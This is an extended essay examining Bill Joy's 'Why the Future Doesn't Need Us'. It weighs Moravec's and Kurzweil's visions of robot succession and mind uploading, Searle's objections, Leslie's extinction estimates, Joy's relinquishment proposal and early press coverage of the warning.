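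Restrepo ends by describing a loss unrelated to income. If half of us stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but with AGI "we would not be missed". He argues that human skills would not be obsolete, because they would still earn a wage. But the economy would no longer need the people who have them, so those people could be well paid and still be obsolete.

### What Joy left out

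Joy calls the passage "a textbook dystopia" and says that Moravec "is just getting wound up". The completely free market Moravec describes fits that label, but he was not recommending it. In his summary of the book, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he says that people can probably arrange "a comfortable retirement before we fade away" and that chapter 5 suggests ways to do it. Joy quotes the sentences about breathing room but omits Moravec's plan for using it.

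Moravec (1993) gives the details in *The Age of Robots*, an article that shares that chapter's title and much of its material. He did not think shorter working hours would be enough, because robots would displace labour so broadly that the average working day would have to shrink almost to zero. He also thought people could not all live by providing services to one another, because the customers' money ultimately comes from industries such as farming and manufacturing, where people would no longer have jobs. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could pay for. His solution was to tax the robot companies, pay the money out through the social security system and gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth". He called the result "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans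 Moravec*, from the early 1990s, he said of redistribution, "Despite my free-market reflexes, I think this is the only answer."

Moravec expected people to enjoy this life. He compared it to Kuwait, where oil money and foreign labour had freed most citizens from hard work, and to the life of hunter-gatherers, who in a good climate could collect several days' food in an afternoon. Kaczynski had concluded from the example of leisured aristocrats that people without serious goals become demoralised. Both men relied mostly on impressions, but Moravec's examples at least show that people with little work to do aren't always miserable.

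Joy also mentions Moravec's proposal for laws decreeing that robot companies be "nice", but this summary makes the proposal sound sillier than it was. Moravec wanted to build something like the whole of corporate law into the companies' motives, so that they would not want to cheat. Large companies would have to split up, law-abiding ones would have to suppress outlaws, and robots could not vote. Joy quotes Moravec's warning about how dangerous a human could be after becoming an "unbounded superintelligent robot", but omits Moravec's remedy, which was that anyone who wanted such powers would have to give up legal standing as a human being, accept a severance payment and leave Earth.

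The plan has serious weaknesses, and Moravec saw several of them. A community that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away, so a 20 percent tax might be impossible to collect if neighbouring communities charged 5 percent. He told Blair that international regulation could deal with the worst dangers for countries too weak to protect themselves. He also expected companies to study human psychology so closely that they could steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters on whom the pension depends, so the companies could presumably persuade them to accept a smaller one.

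The greatest weakness is in space. High taxes and strict rules would push the companies' riskiest work off the planet. If a parent company failed, its distant branches could redesign themselves with no voters to direct them. Moravec called these branches, together with the former humans, "Exes", and thought those that failed to keep up with their neighbours would probably be eaten. In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger posted passages from the paperback of *Robot* to a mailing list about transhumanism, the movement for enhancing people through technology. In one, Moravec admits that "the genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever", because sooner or later something among the Exes "will come back to bite".

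Joy was fair to say that Moravec expected robots to succeed us and humans to face extinction. The excerpt he quotes mentions that people might first live in high style for a long time. But Joy did not tell his readers how Moravec meant to bring this about, or that Moravec was content with how it ended. If he had, he would have needed to explain what is wrong with a species retiring in comfort and then giving way to something it made.

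### Machines as children

Moravec had already welcomed robots as humanity's successors in *Mind Children* (1988). In extracts on the website organism.earth, he predicts a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but says this future "is not oblivion". In the summary of *Robot*, he says that robots could displace us from existence "rather quickly". He is less alarmed than many people because he regards the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". He thinks we should give them every advantage, as parents do, and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

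The comparison with children is better than it may seem. Every generation dies and leaves the world to the next, and most people do not consider this a catastrophe. They hope their children will be cleverer and happier than they were. Genes seem unlikely to be what matters in this succession, since a descendant ten generations from now will carry, on average, less than a thousandth of a person's genes. People also pass on languages, skills, stories and ideas of right and wrong. A machine could inherit all of these, and might inherit more of them than a child does. Moravec points out that a person's genes usually survive in relatives, whereas much of what the person has learned dies with them. Machines could keep what people learn and carry it to places where a human body would not survive. Someone who cares about what humanity has achieved, and not only about human bodies, has some reason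 to prefer successors that can last.

This way of thinking persists. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told a group of people working in AI that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. The story is one guest's paraphrase, so it does not show how common the view is.

Moravec's comparison of robots to children works only if the machines inherit something from us. The Futurist quotes him as saying that they would "share our goals and values", but he also says that the future belongs to "wild" intelligences beyond our constraints. He gives some reasons to think that these would remain decent: a very long-lived being needs a good reputation, and former humans would have no reason to become psychopaths. But the same intelligences live in an ecology where the slow get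 eaten, and over many redesigns they might keep only the values that helped them compete. Human children who come to despise everything their parents cared about are still their children, but if a machine has neither our genes nor our values, it is not clear why we should call it a child.

Searle's objection that a machine cannot be conscious made no difference to Joy's fears, but it matters to Moravec's favorable view of robots replacing us. If those robots feel nothing, nobody will be there to enjoy what they inherit, and the end of humanity would be much closer to oblivion than Moravec thought. Moravec told Blair that a robot with models of itself and of others would have something "very close to human consciousness". His whole valuation depends on this guess about a question that philosophers have not settled.

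Moravec's claim that succession by machines would be no tragedy is more convincing than his claim that people ought to make way for it. Even if the machines are our children in every sense that matters, it does not follow that we should give up our place to them. Retired parents are not obliged to die because they no longer contribute. In the example above, once the robots' output had grown tenfold, supporting everyone took 2 percent of it, a small share for grown children to spend on their parents.

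Joy rejects the comparison of robots to children, but only after his discussion of Moravec, when he turns to people who move their minds into machines. He says that a robotic existence would probably not be like a human one and that "the robots would in no sense be our children". He does not explain what would make something our child. If it is a similar way of life, many human descendants would not count, since a farmer of the year 1000 would recognise little in the life of a programmer descended from him. Joy might have replied that the programmer still gets hungry, falls in love and grows old, as the farmer did.

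## Merging with machines as another way of being replaced

Moravec expected people to lose a competition with robots, but Kurzweil thought they could avoid losing by becoming machines themselves. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* gives a timetable. By 2019 a $1,000 computer matches a human brain, and by 2029 a computer at that price matches a thousand brains. By then people can connect their brains directly to computers, and implants are starting to improve their sight, hearing, memory and reasoning. Machines claim to be conscious, and most people believe them. By 2099 humans who exist as software vastly outnumber those who still think with neurons, and most conscious beings have no permanent body.

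Kurzweil saw merging with machines as a way to survive because he equated a person with the information in the brain. "We will be software, not hardware", he wrote. Since software can outlast any machine that runs it, he thought people could become immortal by making frequent backups.

People might become mostly machine without an operation to move the mind. In a later passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to gain a "foothold" in the brain through implants and tiny robots, then keep growing while the biological part stayed the same. Suppose a woman's implants start with a thousandth of her brain's power and double in power every year. They match her brain after ten years and have a thousand times its power after twenty. If her neurons then died of old age, Kurzweil could say that she had lost about a tenth of one percent of her mind.

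Kurzweil opens his book by predicting that within a century humans will no longer be the most intelligent beings on the planet. He immediately takes this back, because its truth "depends on how we define human". Unless the woman's software counts as human, humanity has been completely superseded, although nobody has attacked anyone and everybody involved may be delighted.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

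One worry about uploading is that the program would only be a copy of the person, who would die in the process. Moravec designed an operation to answer this worry. The best-known version is in *Mind Children*, but Moravec (1986) had described it two years earlier in *Dualism Through Reductionism*.

In Moravec's procedure, the patient stays awake while a robot surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that models them and runs it on a computer beside the table. Tiny relays let the patient switch between the neurons and the program by pressing a button. If she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so this would take about 27 years at one clump a second, but the surgeon could work on many clumps at once. At the end, her skull is empty and the computer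 goes into a new body. According to Moravec, she has not lost consciousness or even her train of thought.

The argument is that replacing 100 neurons with something that does the same job cannot kill a person. If the patient survives the first replacement, she should survive the second for the same reason, and so on to the last.

A similar argument would show that nobody ever goes bald, since losing one hair never makes someone bald. Moravec's version is stronger, because each lost hair makes a small difference, while each program is supposed to make none. But the program must then do everything important that the neurons did, and pressing the button cannot test that. The patient will report a change only if different signals reach the parts of her brain that control speech. The surgeon has designed the program to keep those signals the same, so she would say she felt fine even if her experience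 were slowly fading.

The operation also doesn't fully get rid of the copy. Suppose a second surgeon saves the discarded neurons and puts them back together. One woman now has the patient's old brain, another has her uninterrupted train of thought, and each says she is the patient. Moravec would accept both claims. He rejected "body identity", the view that a person is a particular body, in favour of "pattern identity", which makes a person the process going on in the head and body. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved", he wrote, and he called the rest "mere jelly".

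In Moravec's view, two copies become different people only as their experiences diverge, so killing one at once would destroy nobody, but killing one after a year would be murder. This view is consistent, but few people would agree to be shot because a copy made a moment ago was safe in the next room. Moravec called such reluctance an "evolutionary hangover" from a time when each person had only one body. He may be right about its origin, but that does not show that the reluctance is mistaken.

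### Searle's objection

Searle, who had argued with Kurzweil in the hotel bar, reviewed his book for The New York Review of Books in April 1999. He granted all of Kurzweil's predictions about computing power but said they were irrelevant to consciousness. He saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of a brain to have experiences than to expect a perfect simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza.

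Searle based this on his Chinese Room argument of 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions written in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program, because it also only shuffles symbols.

Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books the following month. He said the understanding belonged to the whole system, not to the man, just as he himself understood English although none of his neurons did. He added that a well-designed artificial stomach could digest the pizza, and that he was proposing "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain, not mere simulations. Searle answered that this phrase hid the problem. A pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to a person in the answers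 it gives, but it does not have the thoughts a person has while doing sums.

Searle was less hostile to gradual replacement than this exchange suggests. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied having claimed that being made of transistors prevents a computer from being conscious. In his review he allowed that an artificial brain might be conscious if it duplicated the power of neurons to cause consciousness. He objected only to the claim that running the right program was enough for consciousness. He could therefore have accepted some replacement brains, but he had no reason to believe that the one in Moravec's operation would be conscious, since programs take over from the neurons.

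Kurzweil's best evidence was that deaf people already hear with cochlear implants. Such an implant sends electric currents into the auditory nerve, and a living brain processes the resulting signals. The first program in Moravec's operation also passes real signals to living neurons. By the time the surgeon reaches the last clump, the other programs only pass numbers to one another. The success of implants therefore supports the early stages of the operation much better than the final ones.

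Searle admitted that he could not prove a computer was not conscious, just as he could not prove his chair was not. Neither he nor Kurzweil could explain how brains produce consciousness, so neither could settle the matter. But if Searle was right about programs, uploading would kill everyone who went through with it, even though their friends would receive messages from the programs saying it had gone well. The critic Filiss, in *Uploading*, called it perhaps "the most perfect (if unintentional) method of wiping out the human race".

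Joy had heard Searle's objection that robots couldn't be conscious, but he does not use it against uploading. He writes of people "downloading our consciousnesses" as though consciousness would survive the transfer. His complaint therefore has to hold even if the uploaded people are conscious and happy.

### The dinner with Hillis

Over dinner in Los Angeles, Hillis told Joy that people would get used to merging with machines because the changes would be gradual. This surprised Joy, though less so once he remembered Hillis's remark in Kurzweil's book about taking a silicon body. Hillis thought carefully about the future, and had started a foundation to build a clock that would run for 10,000 years, in the hope of making people think further ahead. Joy concluded that Hillis was "at peace with this process and its attendant risks", while he himself was not.

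Hillis was probably right that people would get used to merging with machines. A person with an implant for Parkinson's disease is glad of it, and the next person might want one for a failing memory. If each step helps somebody, people may never feel that they are giving up being human. But people also get used to losses. Someone who slowly goes deaf may stop missing birdsong, but it is still a loss. Predicting that people would stop minding does not show that merging is harmless. Hillis would also have had to say what they would be like afterwards.

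Joy could have made this reply, but he turns instead to a novel in which a biologist releases a plague, and then to the Borg of *Star Trek*, a hive of creatures that are partly biological and partly robotic. The Borg are an odd answer to Hillis, who had described people merging with machines voluntarily and without violence. Joy stresses the Borg's "strong destructive streak", and in the series they absorb people by force.

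### What Joy would have needed to show

Joy later answers Kurzweil directly, in two sentences. In the first, he asks what the chances are that people who had moved into their technology would "be ourselves or even human". In the second, he says that robots would probably not live as humans do and would not be our children, and he ends with the fear that "our humanity may well be lost". He then moves on to genetic engineering. The philosopher Max More was among those who complained about this passage.

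Joy gives almost no argument for these claims. The closest he comes to a reason is that a robot's life would be unfamiliar, but he does not say which differences from human life matter. His remark about children answers Moravec better than it answers Kurzweil, who claimed that the woman who uploads is still alive. If Kurzweil is right, she is the same person after uploading, as a patient is after surgery, so the comparison with children does not apply to her.

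"Ourselves" and "human" also raise separate questions. An exact replica of a man who died last year, with his memories and temperament, might be as human as anyone and still not be him. A woman who lived for a thousand years and changed a little each year, until she had no body, no fear and no interest in other people, might be the same person but no longer human in any sense that matters to us. If uploading fails to preserve the person, it kills them, and Joy could object to it for the same reason he objects to a plague. If it preserves the person but not their humanity, nobody has died, and Joy would need to explain why the change is bad. Only this second objection would make supersession a harm in itself.

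Charles Rubin supplied some of the missing argument in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003). He thought Moravec treated the body as trivial, although people's longings and duties depend on having one. An uploaded person would think much faster, never need to forget anything and have different senses. Rubin compared her relation to her former self with an adult's relation to the baby she once was and cannot remember. He concluded that uploading might well mean the death of the self. But the comparison also helps Kurzweil, because nobody regards growing up as a death.

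Rubin is more persuasive about what uploading is worth. People want to upload because they fear death and have desires that their bodies frustrate. The uploaded being may have neither, so it may not care about what it was created to secure. Moravec conceded much of this. He wrote that immortals would have to "die bit by bit" to keep up with their competitors, and that their present memories would at best end up in a dusty archive. In 1986 he expected people to trade memories until the idea of "you" became fuzzy. In a 1993 article that Filiss quotes, he said that a mind freed from every trace of a body "could in no sense be considered any longer human". This is a stronger claim than any Joy makes, and it comes from an advocate of uploading. However, it concerns changes people might make after the transfer, which they could perhaps refuse.

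Joy comes closest to an argument about value near the end of the essay. He had met the writer Jacques Attali, who distinguished four utopias: eternity, liberty, equality and fraternity, the last of which ties each person's happiness to the happiness of others. Joy says this clarified his problem with Kurzweil's dream: eternity through robotics "may not be the most desirable utopia," and pursuing it was dangerous. The first objection would apply even if the pursuit were safe. But Joy gives no reason to think that uploaded people would care less about each other, and the people Moravec imagines, who share one another's memories, might care more.

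### The best reply from Kurzweil's side

Kurzweil could answer that Joy compares uploading with the wrong alternative. An eighty-year-old woman with a failing heart cannot stay as she is. If she refuses to upload, she will soon die, and none of her humanity will survive. If the operation works, she wakes up loving the same people and the same music. She may change over the next thousand years, but she would have those years. Most people would not refuse a cure for cancer because it might let them live long enough to become someone different. Joy would have to say which of her implants took away her humanity, and it is hard to see how he could pick one.

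Joy could have drawn a better response from his experience with software than the one he made. He warned about overconfident engineers but did not apply the warning to people who would themselves be software. If the surgeon's programs were wrong for only one clump in a million, the woman would leave the table with about 860 faulty clumps. She might not notice them, because they could be in the parts of her mind she would use to look for them. Better engineering might solve this problem, so it is a reason to delay uploading rather than to rule it out.

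Kurzweil's reply also works much better for the dying than for the young. He forecasts that by 2099, people without implants will be unable to take part meaningfully in conversations with people who have them. A healthy woman of twenty might then accept implants, and later upload, because she could not otherwise hold a job or talk to her friends. She would be giving up a human life she might have preferred, because everyone around her had already given up theirs rather than to escape death, which would still be sixty years away.

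## What the essay itself treats as the harm

Joy may have objected only to people dying, or also to machines taking people's place even if nobody died. He may never have asked himself which he minded, because he expected the two to happen together. What he thought the harm was determines whether his warning covers a healthy young woman who gives up her body to keep up with her friends. She may have lost something, but nobody has killed her. Each reading has some support in the essay, but some of the relevant sentences are steps in Joy's argument, while others only describe his feelings.

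### The turn to mass destruction

Up to the dinner with Hillis, the essay is about people who are no longer needed, cannot afford to live, or turn into machines. Then, less than a fifth of the way through, Joy writes that he "suddenly remembered" Frank Herbert's *The White Plague*, a novel he had read almost twenty years earlier. In it, a molecular biologist goes insane after his family is murdered and takes revenge by releasing a new disease. Joy adds in parentheses, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist."

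That remark changes Kaczynski's role in the essay from making an argument about dependence on machines to being an example of a man who might have killed millions if he had trained in a different subject. Joy doesn't mention him again outside the notes, but what follows centres on people like him. Joy warns of the "terrible empowerment of extreme individuals" and coins the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for what they could do.

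Kaczynski's argument does not lead to a plague. Machines could take every job and a biologist could build a dangerous virus, but either could happen without the other. Joy connects the two by association. The novel reminds him of the Borg, and he asks why he had not worried earlier about "such robotic dystopias", although the plague in the novel has nothing to do with robots.

His answer, that people had overlooked self-replication, fits the plague much better than it fits Kaczynski's futures. An elite could do without everyone else even if its machines came from ordinary factories and couldn't copy themselves. Self-replication matters more in Moravec's scenario because it makes robots cheap, but his robots harm people by raising the price of land, which they can do without getting out of control.

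After the turn, Joy says little about obsolescence and does not mention wages, taxes or the elite again. His survey of the three fields has four paragraphs on robotics, eight on genetic engineering and about a dozen on nanotechnology. When he mentions work again, he describes a dream in which machines restore us to Eden by giving us lives of leisure. He objects that we might not survive the robots, not that such leisure would be bad for us. He cites the historian George Dyson, who suspected that nature was on the side of the machines.

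Joy's worry is clearest in his pages on genetic engineering. He says that if people re-engineered themselves into several unequal species, they would threaten the idea of equality on which democracy rests. This resembles obsolescence, since an ordinary person might have little to offer a much abler species. But Joy ranks this harm, which could leave everyone alive, below a lethal one, saying that his "own major concern" is the narrower one that someone will create a White Plague.

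Kurzweil predicted that in the new century the Luddites' worry about livelihoods would broaden into a worry about "the essential nature of human beings". Joy also starts with livelihoods, but most of his essay is about human survival rather than human nature.

Joy's priorities seem to have lasted. In 2005 he and Kurzweil wrote an opinion article for The New York Times criticising the publication of the genome of the 1918 flu virus. Kurzweil told The Register's *TechScape* (2005) that people thought of him as the optimist and Joy as the pessimist, but that the two of them agreed about both the promise and the peril. A virus would be a disaster on either man's view, so they could agree about it more easily than about uploading.

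### What the extinction odds count

The probabilities Joy cites seem to support the view that he was worried about death. He asks "How high are the extinction risks?" and answers with Leslie's figure of at least 30 percent and Kurzweil's better than even chance of "making it through". But the two men were probably estimating different things.

Leslie's figure covers five centuries, which Joy doesn't mention. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, the engineer Ronald Bracewell's 1996 review of Leslie's book in Times Higher Education, quotes Leslie as putting humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for that long at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which Leslie called "encouragingly high". Joy gave the same estimate as a 30 percent risk and said it was not encouraging. If the risk were the same in every century, it would be about 7 percent for the twenty-first, the century Joy was writing about. Leslie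 may have thought the near future more dangerous than later centuries, in which case his figure for this century would be higher.

The estimate also depends on a disputed argument. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) wrote that he first guessed 5 percent after considering the dangers, then raised this to 40 percent because of the **doomsday argument**, which he credited to the cosmologist Brandon Carter. About a tenth of all humans ever born are alive now. If humanity died out soon, we would have lived at a fairly ordinary time. If it lasted for many more centuries, perhaps only one human in 10,000 would have lived when we do. Leslie thought we should hesitate to believe we are so unusual, and that early extinction is therefore more likely than it first appears.

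The size of the change follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much better it predicts what we observe. A 5 percent risk means odds of 1 to 19. With Leslie's numbers, early extinction makes our position 1,000 times more likely, so the odds become 1,000 to 19, or about 98 percent. Leslie's 40 percent means odds of 2 to 3, only about 13 times his starting odds. He evidently gave the argument much less than its full weight, and he did not explain in the article why he stopped at 40 percent. Bracewell similarly complained that, after so much technical discussion of risk in the book, Leslie should have calculated a combined probability instead of saying what he felt inclined to say.

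In a footnote, Joy presents the doomsday argument as a reason to put the risk well above 30 percent. But if Leslie reached his 30 percent the same way he reached the 40 percent in his article, most of it already comes from the doomsday argument. A reader who rejects the argument might be left with a risk of about 5 percent over 500 years.

Leslie also counted risks that don't involve killing people. Bracewell's list of the risks in the book includes nuclear war and asteroids, but also "unwillingness to rear children". In his article, Leslie says that several people working on artificial intelligence thought it might be good if computers replaced "absolutely all of us", because the computers could be happier, longer-lived and smarter. Leslie considered this a threat. He doubted that computers would ever be conscious, and without consciousness they could not have lives worth living. In *Risking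 human extinction* (1999), he still listed the complete replacement of humans by computers among the dangers. So his extinction risk includes supersession, whether or not anyone dies early.

The doomsday argument concerns only how many humans there will ever be, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases either. If everybody uploaded in the next century and the uploaded people did not count as human, the total would be just as small as if a plague had killed everyone.

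When the imaginary reader in Kurzweil's book asks whether we are risking the survival of the human race for a spiritual quest, Kurzweil answers, "Yeah, basically". But he thought a person was the information in a brain, so he would presumably have said that humanity had survived if everyone were uploaded. Leslie might well have considered that extinction. Joy puts their estimates in one sentence without saying which view he would have taken.

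Joy adds that the estimates leave out "many horrid outcomes that lie short of extinction", but he doesn't name any. A war that killed five billion people would qualify, and so might the comfortable life Kaczynski describes, in which people are reduced to domestic animals. The remark shows that Joy feared more than extinction, but he may still have been thinking only of outcomes in which people die.

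### Joy's discomfort about a replacement species

The best evidence that Joy minded being replaced is his reaction to the thought that he might be making tools for building "the technology that may replace our species". He says he feels "very uncomfortable" about this, and explains that his long struggle to make software reliable leads him to expect a worse future than some people imagine.

Unreliable software is a reason to expect the replacement to fail, but it does not explain what would be wrong with a replacement that succeeded. If unreliable software was Joy's only reason for discomfort, he should have become more comfortable as software improved.

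Near the end of the essay, Joy says that he is still working to make software more reliable. He adds that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe this work made the world less safe, and that he can imagine that day coming. But he does not notice that more reliable software would also make a replacement species easier to build. Each success in his work would therefore bring the replacement closer while weakening his stated objection to it.

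However, Joy felt the discomfort before he explained it, and people often give practical reasons for more fundamental objections. Wired's readers were more likely to listen to an engineer talking about bugs than to one talking about the dignity of the species. Several other passages suggest that Joy objected to replacement itself, though most of them are weaker evidence than they first appear.

In one passage, Joy describes his grandmother, a nurse who opposed the overuse of antibiotics. He thinks she would have found it very arrogant to design a robotic "replacement species" when we have so much trouble making simple things work and managing ourselves. This is again an objection to incompetent designers. He adds that she understood "the order of life" and the need to respect it, which sounds like an objection to replacement however well people do it. But she did not think nature was sacred.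 She objected to unnecessary antibiotics, and Joy mentions that better treatments had helped his diabetic grandfather. He also says we lack her humility "at our peril", so even here he is warning about consequences.

Joy's memories of *Star Trek* are more telling. As a teenager he loved Gene Roddenberry's vision of a future in which "ethical humans, not robots, dominated", and he made it part of his own dream. Someone with that dream would be disappointed by a future that belonged to robots, even if the robots were kind. But Joy is describing a boyhood preference, and he gives the reader no reason to share it.

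Joy also makes an odd remark about gray goo, calling it a depressing end to the human adventure, "far worse than mere fire or ice". If only human deaths mattered, a fire that killed everyone would be just as bad. He may have meant that gray goo would also destroy every other living thing, or he may have hated the thought of something so worthless taking our place. He repeats Drexler's remark that such replicators might be superior in an evolutionary sense without being valuable. Joy applies this only to the goo, though he could also have used it against Moravec, since robots that outcompete people need not be better than people in any way that matters.

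On the other hand, Joy seems to have once enjoyed a small, voluntary version of obsolescence. When he first read Drexler's book in the 1980s, it gave him "a sense of calm". If nanotechnology was going to solve most problems anyway, he did not need to solve so many himself, and it made no sense to stay up all night working. He decided that he "might as well enjoy life more in the here and now". His calm ended when he learned that nanotechnology might soon be practical and then reread Drexler's chapter on its dangers.

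Near the end of the essay, Joy quotes a Greek definition of happiness as using one's "vital powers along lines of excellence" with enough scope to do so. He says that people need meaningful challenges to be happy "in whatever is to come". This idea is close to Kaczynski's power process, and it could support a good argument against obsolescence. If machines did everything better than people, a surgeon might have plenty of leisure but little scope for her skill. But Joy does not make this argument. In the next sentence, he says that we need outlets for our creative forces other than endless economic growth, and he seems to be thinking mainly of what inventors would do after giving up dangerous research.

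In the last pages, Joy recalls a scene from the film *Manhattan* in which Woody Allen's character lists things that make life worth living, including Groucho Marx, Cézanne's apples and pears, and the face of the woman he loves. Joy says that we find the essence of our humanity in caring for such things. This is the nearest he comes to saying what replacement might destroy. On this account, replacement by robots that cared about nothing would destroy that essence, but uploading a woman's mind would not if she still loved Cézanne.

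### Who is to be master

Joy also quotes Thoreau's line that we do not ride on the railroad, but "it rides upon us". He then asks, "Which is to be master? Will we survive our technologies?" These are different questions, since a colony may survive for centuries under a foreign master. Joy asks them together and so treats losing control and dying as parts of the same danger. He does much the same when he explains Moravec's view that robots will succeed us as the view that humans "clearly face extinction".

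But the question about mastery points to a complaint that has little to do with death. Joy says that people are entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". He wishes that we could agree, as a species, on what we want and where we are going, and he thinks we would then know what to give up. So he is troubled partly because nobody is deciding. A town that loses its valley because nobody maintained the dam has been careless with its future in a way that a town that votes to flood its valley for a reservoir has not, even though both valleys end up under water.

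Joy's complaint that there is no plan applies to Kaczynski's drift into dependence, even if the machines treat everyone well. But it doesn't apply to every kind of replacement. If people considered the matter carefully and agreed to let machines succeed them, they would have a plan, though Joy might dislike it.

### What relinquishment could prevent

Joy models his proposal on the American decision to abandon biological weapons. That decision rested on a judgement that such weapons were hard to develop but easy to copy, so developing them would create new threats to the United States. This reasoning fits the danger of an engineered plague better than it fits replacement, which one would expect his proposal to prevent if he thought it was a harm in itself. The model is also less encouraging than Joy suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly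 went on developing them.

Joy's proposal to relinquish technologies that are too dangerous does not suit a slow and profitable replacement of humans. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads X-rays better than its doctors. Ten years later, families start buying robots to look after elderly parents. After another twenty years, people with failing memories get implants, and then people with good memories want them too. After 150 years, hardly anyone has a wholly biological brain or a job. An inspector who could close any laboratory in the country might review every year of this history without finding anything too dangerous to allow. Each product helped the people who bought it, and a country that banned it would have been poorer and sicker without being any safer.

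Joy writes that "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" can lead to great power and great danger. But relinquishment requires someone to say which advance to refuse, and if each one is sensible, there may be no good place to stop.

Inspection would be just as difficult. A laboratory making a deadly virus may look like one making a vaccine, but an inspector might find the real difference between them. If the ban is on gradually replacing people with useful machines, selling a useful machine is both the legitimate business and the violation. The ethical code Joy proposes for scientists and engineers has the same limitation. Those who followed it would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction, but they could build an excellent robot nurse without breaking it.

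A much broader kind of relinquishment could prevent machines from replacing people. A government could ban research on any machine as capable as a person, even a safe one. It could also try to withhold the computing power. Joy's forecast relied on molecular electronics, so by that forecast a ban on molecular electronics research would have delayed the robots. In fact, manufacturers kept improving ordinary silicon chips, so the ban would have delayed the robots very little. Joy did not propose giving up faster computers. To justify doing so, he would have had to argue that replacement was worth preventing even if it was safe.

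Joy's remarks about wanting less come closer to a remedy. He quotes Thoreau as saying that we are rich in proportion to the things we can afford to let alone. If people did not want ever more goods or ever longer lives, companies would have less reason to build humanity's successors. But Joy's own reason for restraint is that more knowledge and more things are not worth "such a high risk of total destruction". His argument would give a contented consumer no reason to stop if that risk were absent.

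### A replacement that everyone chooses

Suppose that in 2150 uploading is completely safe. Engineers have tested it for fifty years, and the programs have no faults. Nobody can turn the technology into a weapon, and the machines cannot copy themselves without permission. People who keep their bodies still have an income, a vote and uploaded friends who will slow down to talk to them. After a long public debate, the world agrees to let each person decide. Over the next two centuries, everyone either uploads or dies without having biological children. The uploaded people are conscious and still fond of each other. The last biological human, who never wanted to upload, dies at 97.

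Most of Joy's objections do not apply to this case, because there is no plague or gray goo, the software works, and people have decided together where they are going. One that might is his doubt that people who moved into machines would still be themselves, or even human. But he presents this as a question of likelihood, and the people in this case have kept the love and care that he later calls the essence of our humanity. He does not name anything else that the doubt might be about.

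He could still say that eternity "may not be the most desirable utopia", and that he would have preferred Roddenberry's future. He might well feel sad about the woman in the garden. The mood he reports at the essay's end, "at least a bit melancholic", fits somebody watching his own kind slowly disappear better than somebody who fears the death of everyone he knows. The text implies that Joy would regret this future, but it gives him no argument for preventing it, because a preference and a sad mood would not justify forbidding billions of people to do what they had chosen.

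The text best supports the reading that Joy disliked both death and replacement by machines but hardly ever separated them, because he expected any replacement to go badly. A concern only with death would leave too much unexplained, including his discomfort at helping to build a successor and his insistence that robots would not be our children. But if he had considered replacement a separate harm, he would have needed a reason that still held when the machines worked, and probably a different remedy. He separates the two most clearly when he doubts that eternity would be a utopia, but even there he develops only the danger of pursuing it.

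This may not have mattered for Joy's immediate purpose. If replacing people was likely to kill them, he had enough reason to oppose it without deciding whether he would also oppose a gentler version. But his argument then depends on the replacement going badly, so Hillis could have accepted everything Joy wrote about plagues and still looked forward to having a silicon body.

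## How the press and the public received the warning

The first newspaper report of Joy's essay came out on 12 March 2000, a day before the magazine went on sale, so some people formed opinions of the warning before they could read it. Like most later coverage, the report focused on the risk of people being killed. Readers who discussed the essay online had more to say about people being replaced, and several did not mind the idea.

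### The first week

In the Washington Post, Garreau began with Joy's suggestion that new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within the next two generations. The phrase is in quotation marks, so it is presumably Joy's, but Garreau does not say whether Joy wrote it or said it in their telephone interview, and neither man explains it. It could mean a plague that leaves a few thousand survivors, or a world in which everyone has uploaded their minds to computers.

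The rest of Garreau's report in the Post focuses on the plague. Joy told Garreau that recalling something that copies itself would be like trying to eradicate mosquitoes, and that the danger came from "one crazy person doing something very bad". Garreau mentions that robots might become more intelligent than people and replicate, but not that they might take anyone's job or land, or that Joy had started from people who survive but are not needed. He also writes that Joy agreed with a core argument of Kaczynski's, that advanced technology threatens the human species.

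Garreau asked Joy how he personally would stop all this. Joy said that Sun had always struggled with being an ethical innovator and that its people were tool builders, before adding, "I'm trailing off here." Joy expected some people to dismiss the warning because the Y2K computer bug had done little damage two months earlier.

Markoff came closer to covering the first part of the essay the next day in the New York Times. He gave one sentence to superintelligent machines that could compete with their makers for resources, and named Moravec's book among those that had discussed the possibility. But he did not explain that the competition might work through prices, and wrote more about designed diseases and escaped replicators. He compared the replicators to ice-nine, the substance that freezes the oceans in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. When he asked Joy whether a technological species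 could expect to survive its own market-driven inventions, Joy said yes, "but not without additional care".

Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist on leave from his job as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightens them. He said the most common prediction was that the next generation of technology is really different. This describes Joy's argument, which depends on self-replication being new. But a long record of false alarms is only a reason to be suspicious of such claims. Someone who said in 1940 that nuclear weapons would be really different from earlier bombs would have been right. To refute Joy, Myhrvold would have had to explain why self-replication did not matter, and Markoff does not quote him on that.

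Markoff also wrote that the essay was 20,000 words long, but it has about 12,000. *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, a short article on the attention Joy was getting, gives the same wrong figure, so its author either copied Markoff or used the same source. The article lists Joy's broadcast appearances between 13 and 17 March: NPR, Charlie Rose, CNN, Good Morning America, CNBC, Fox News and Canada's CBC.

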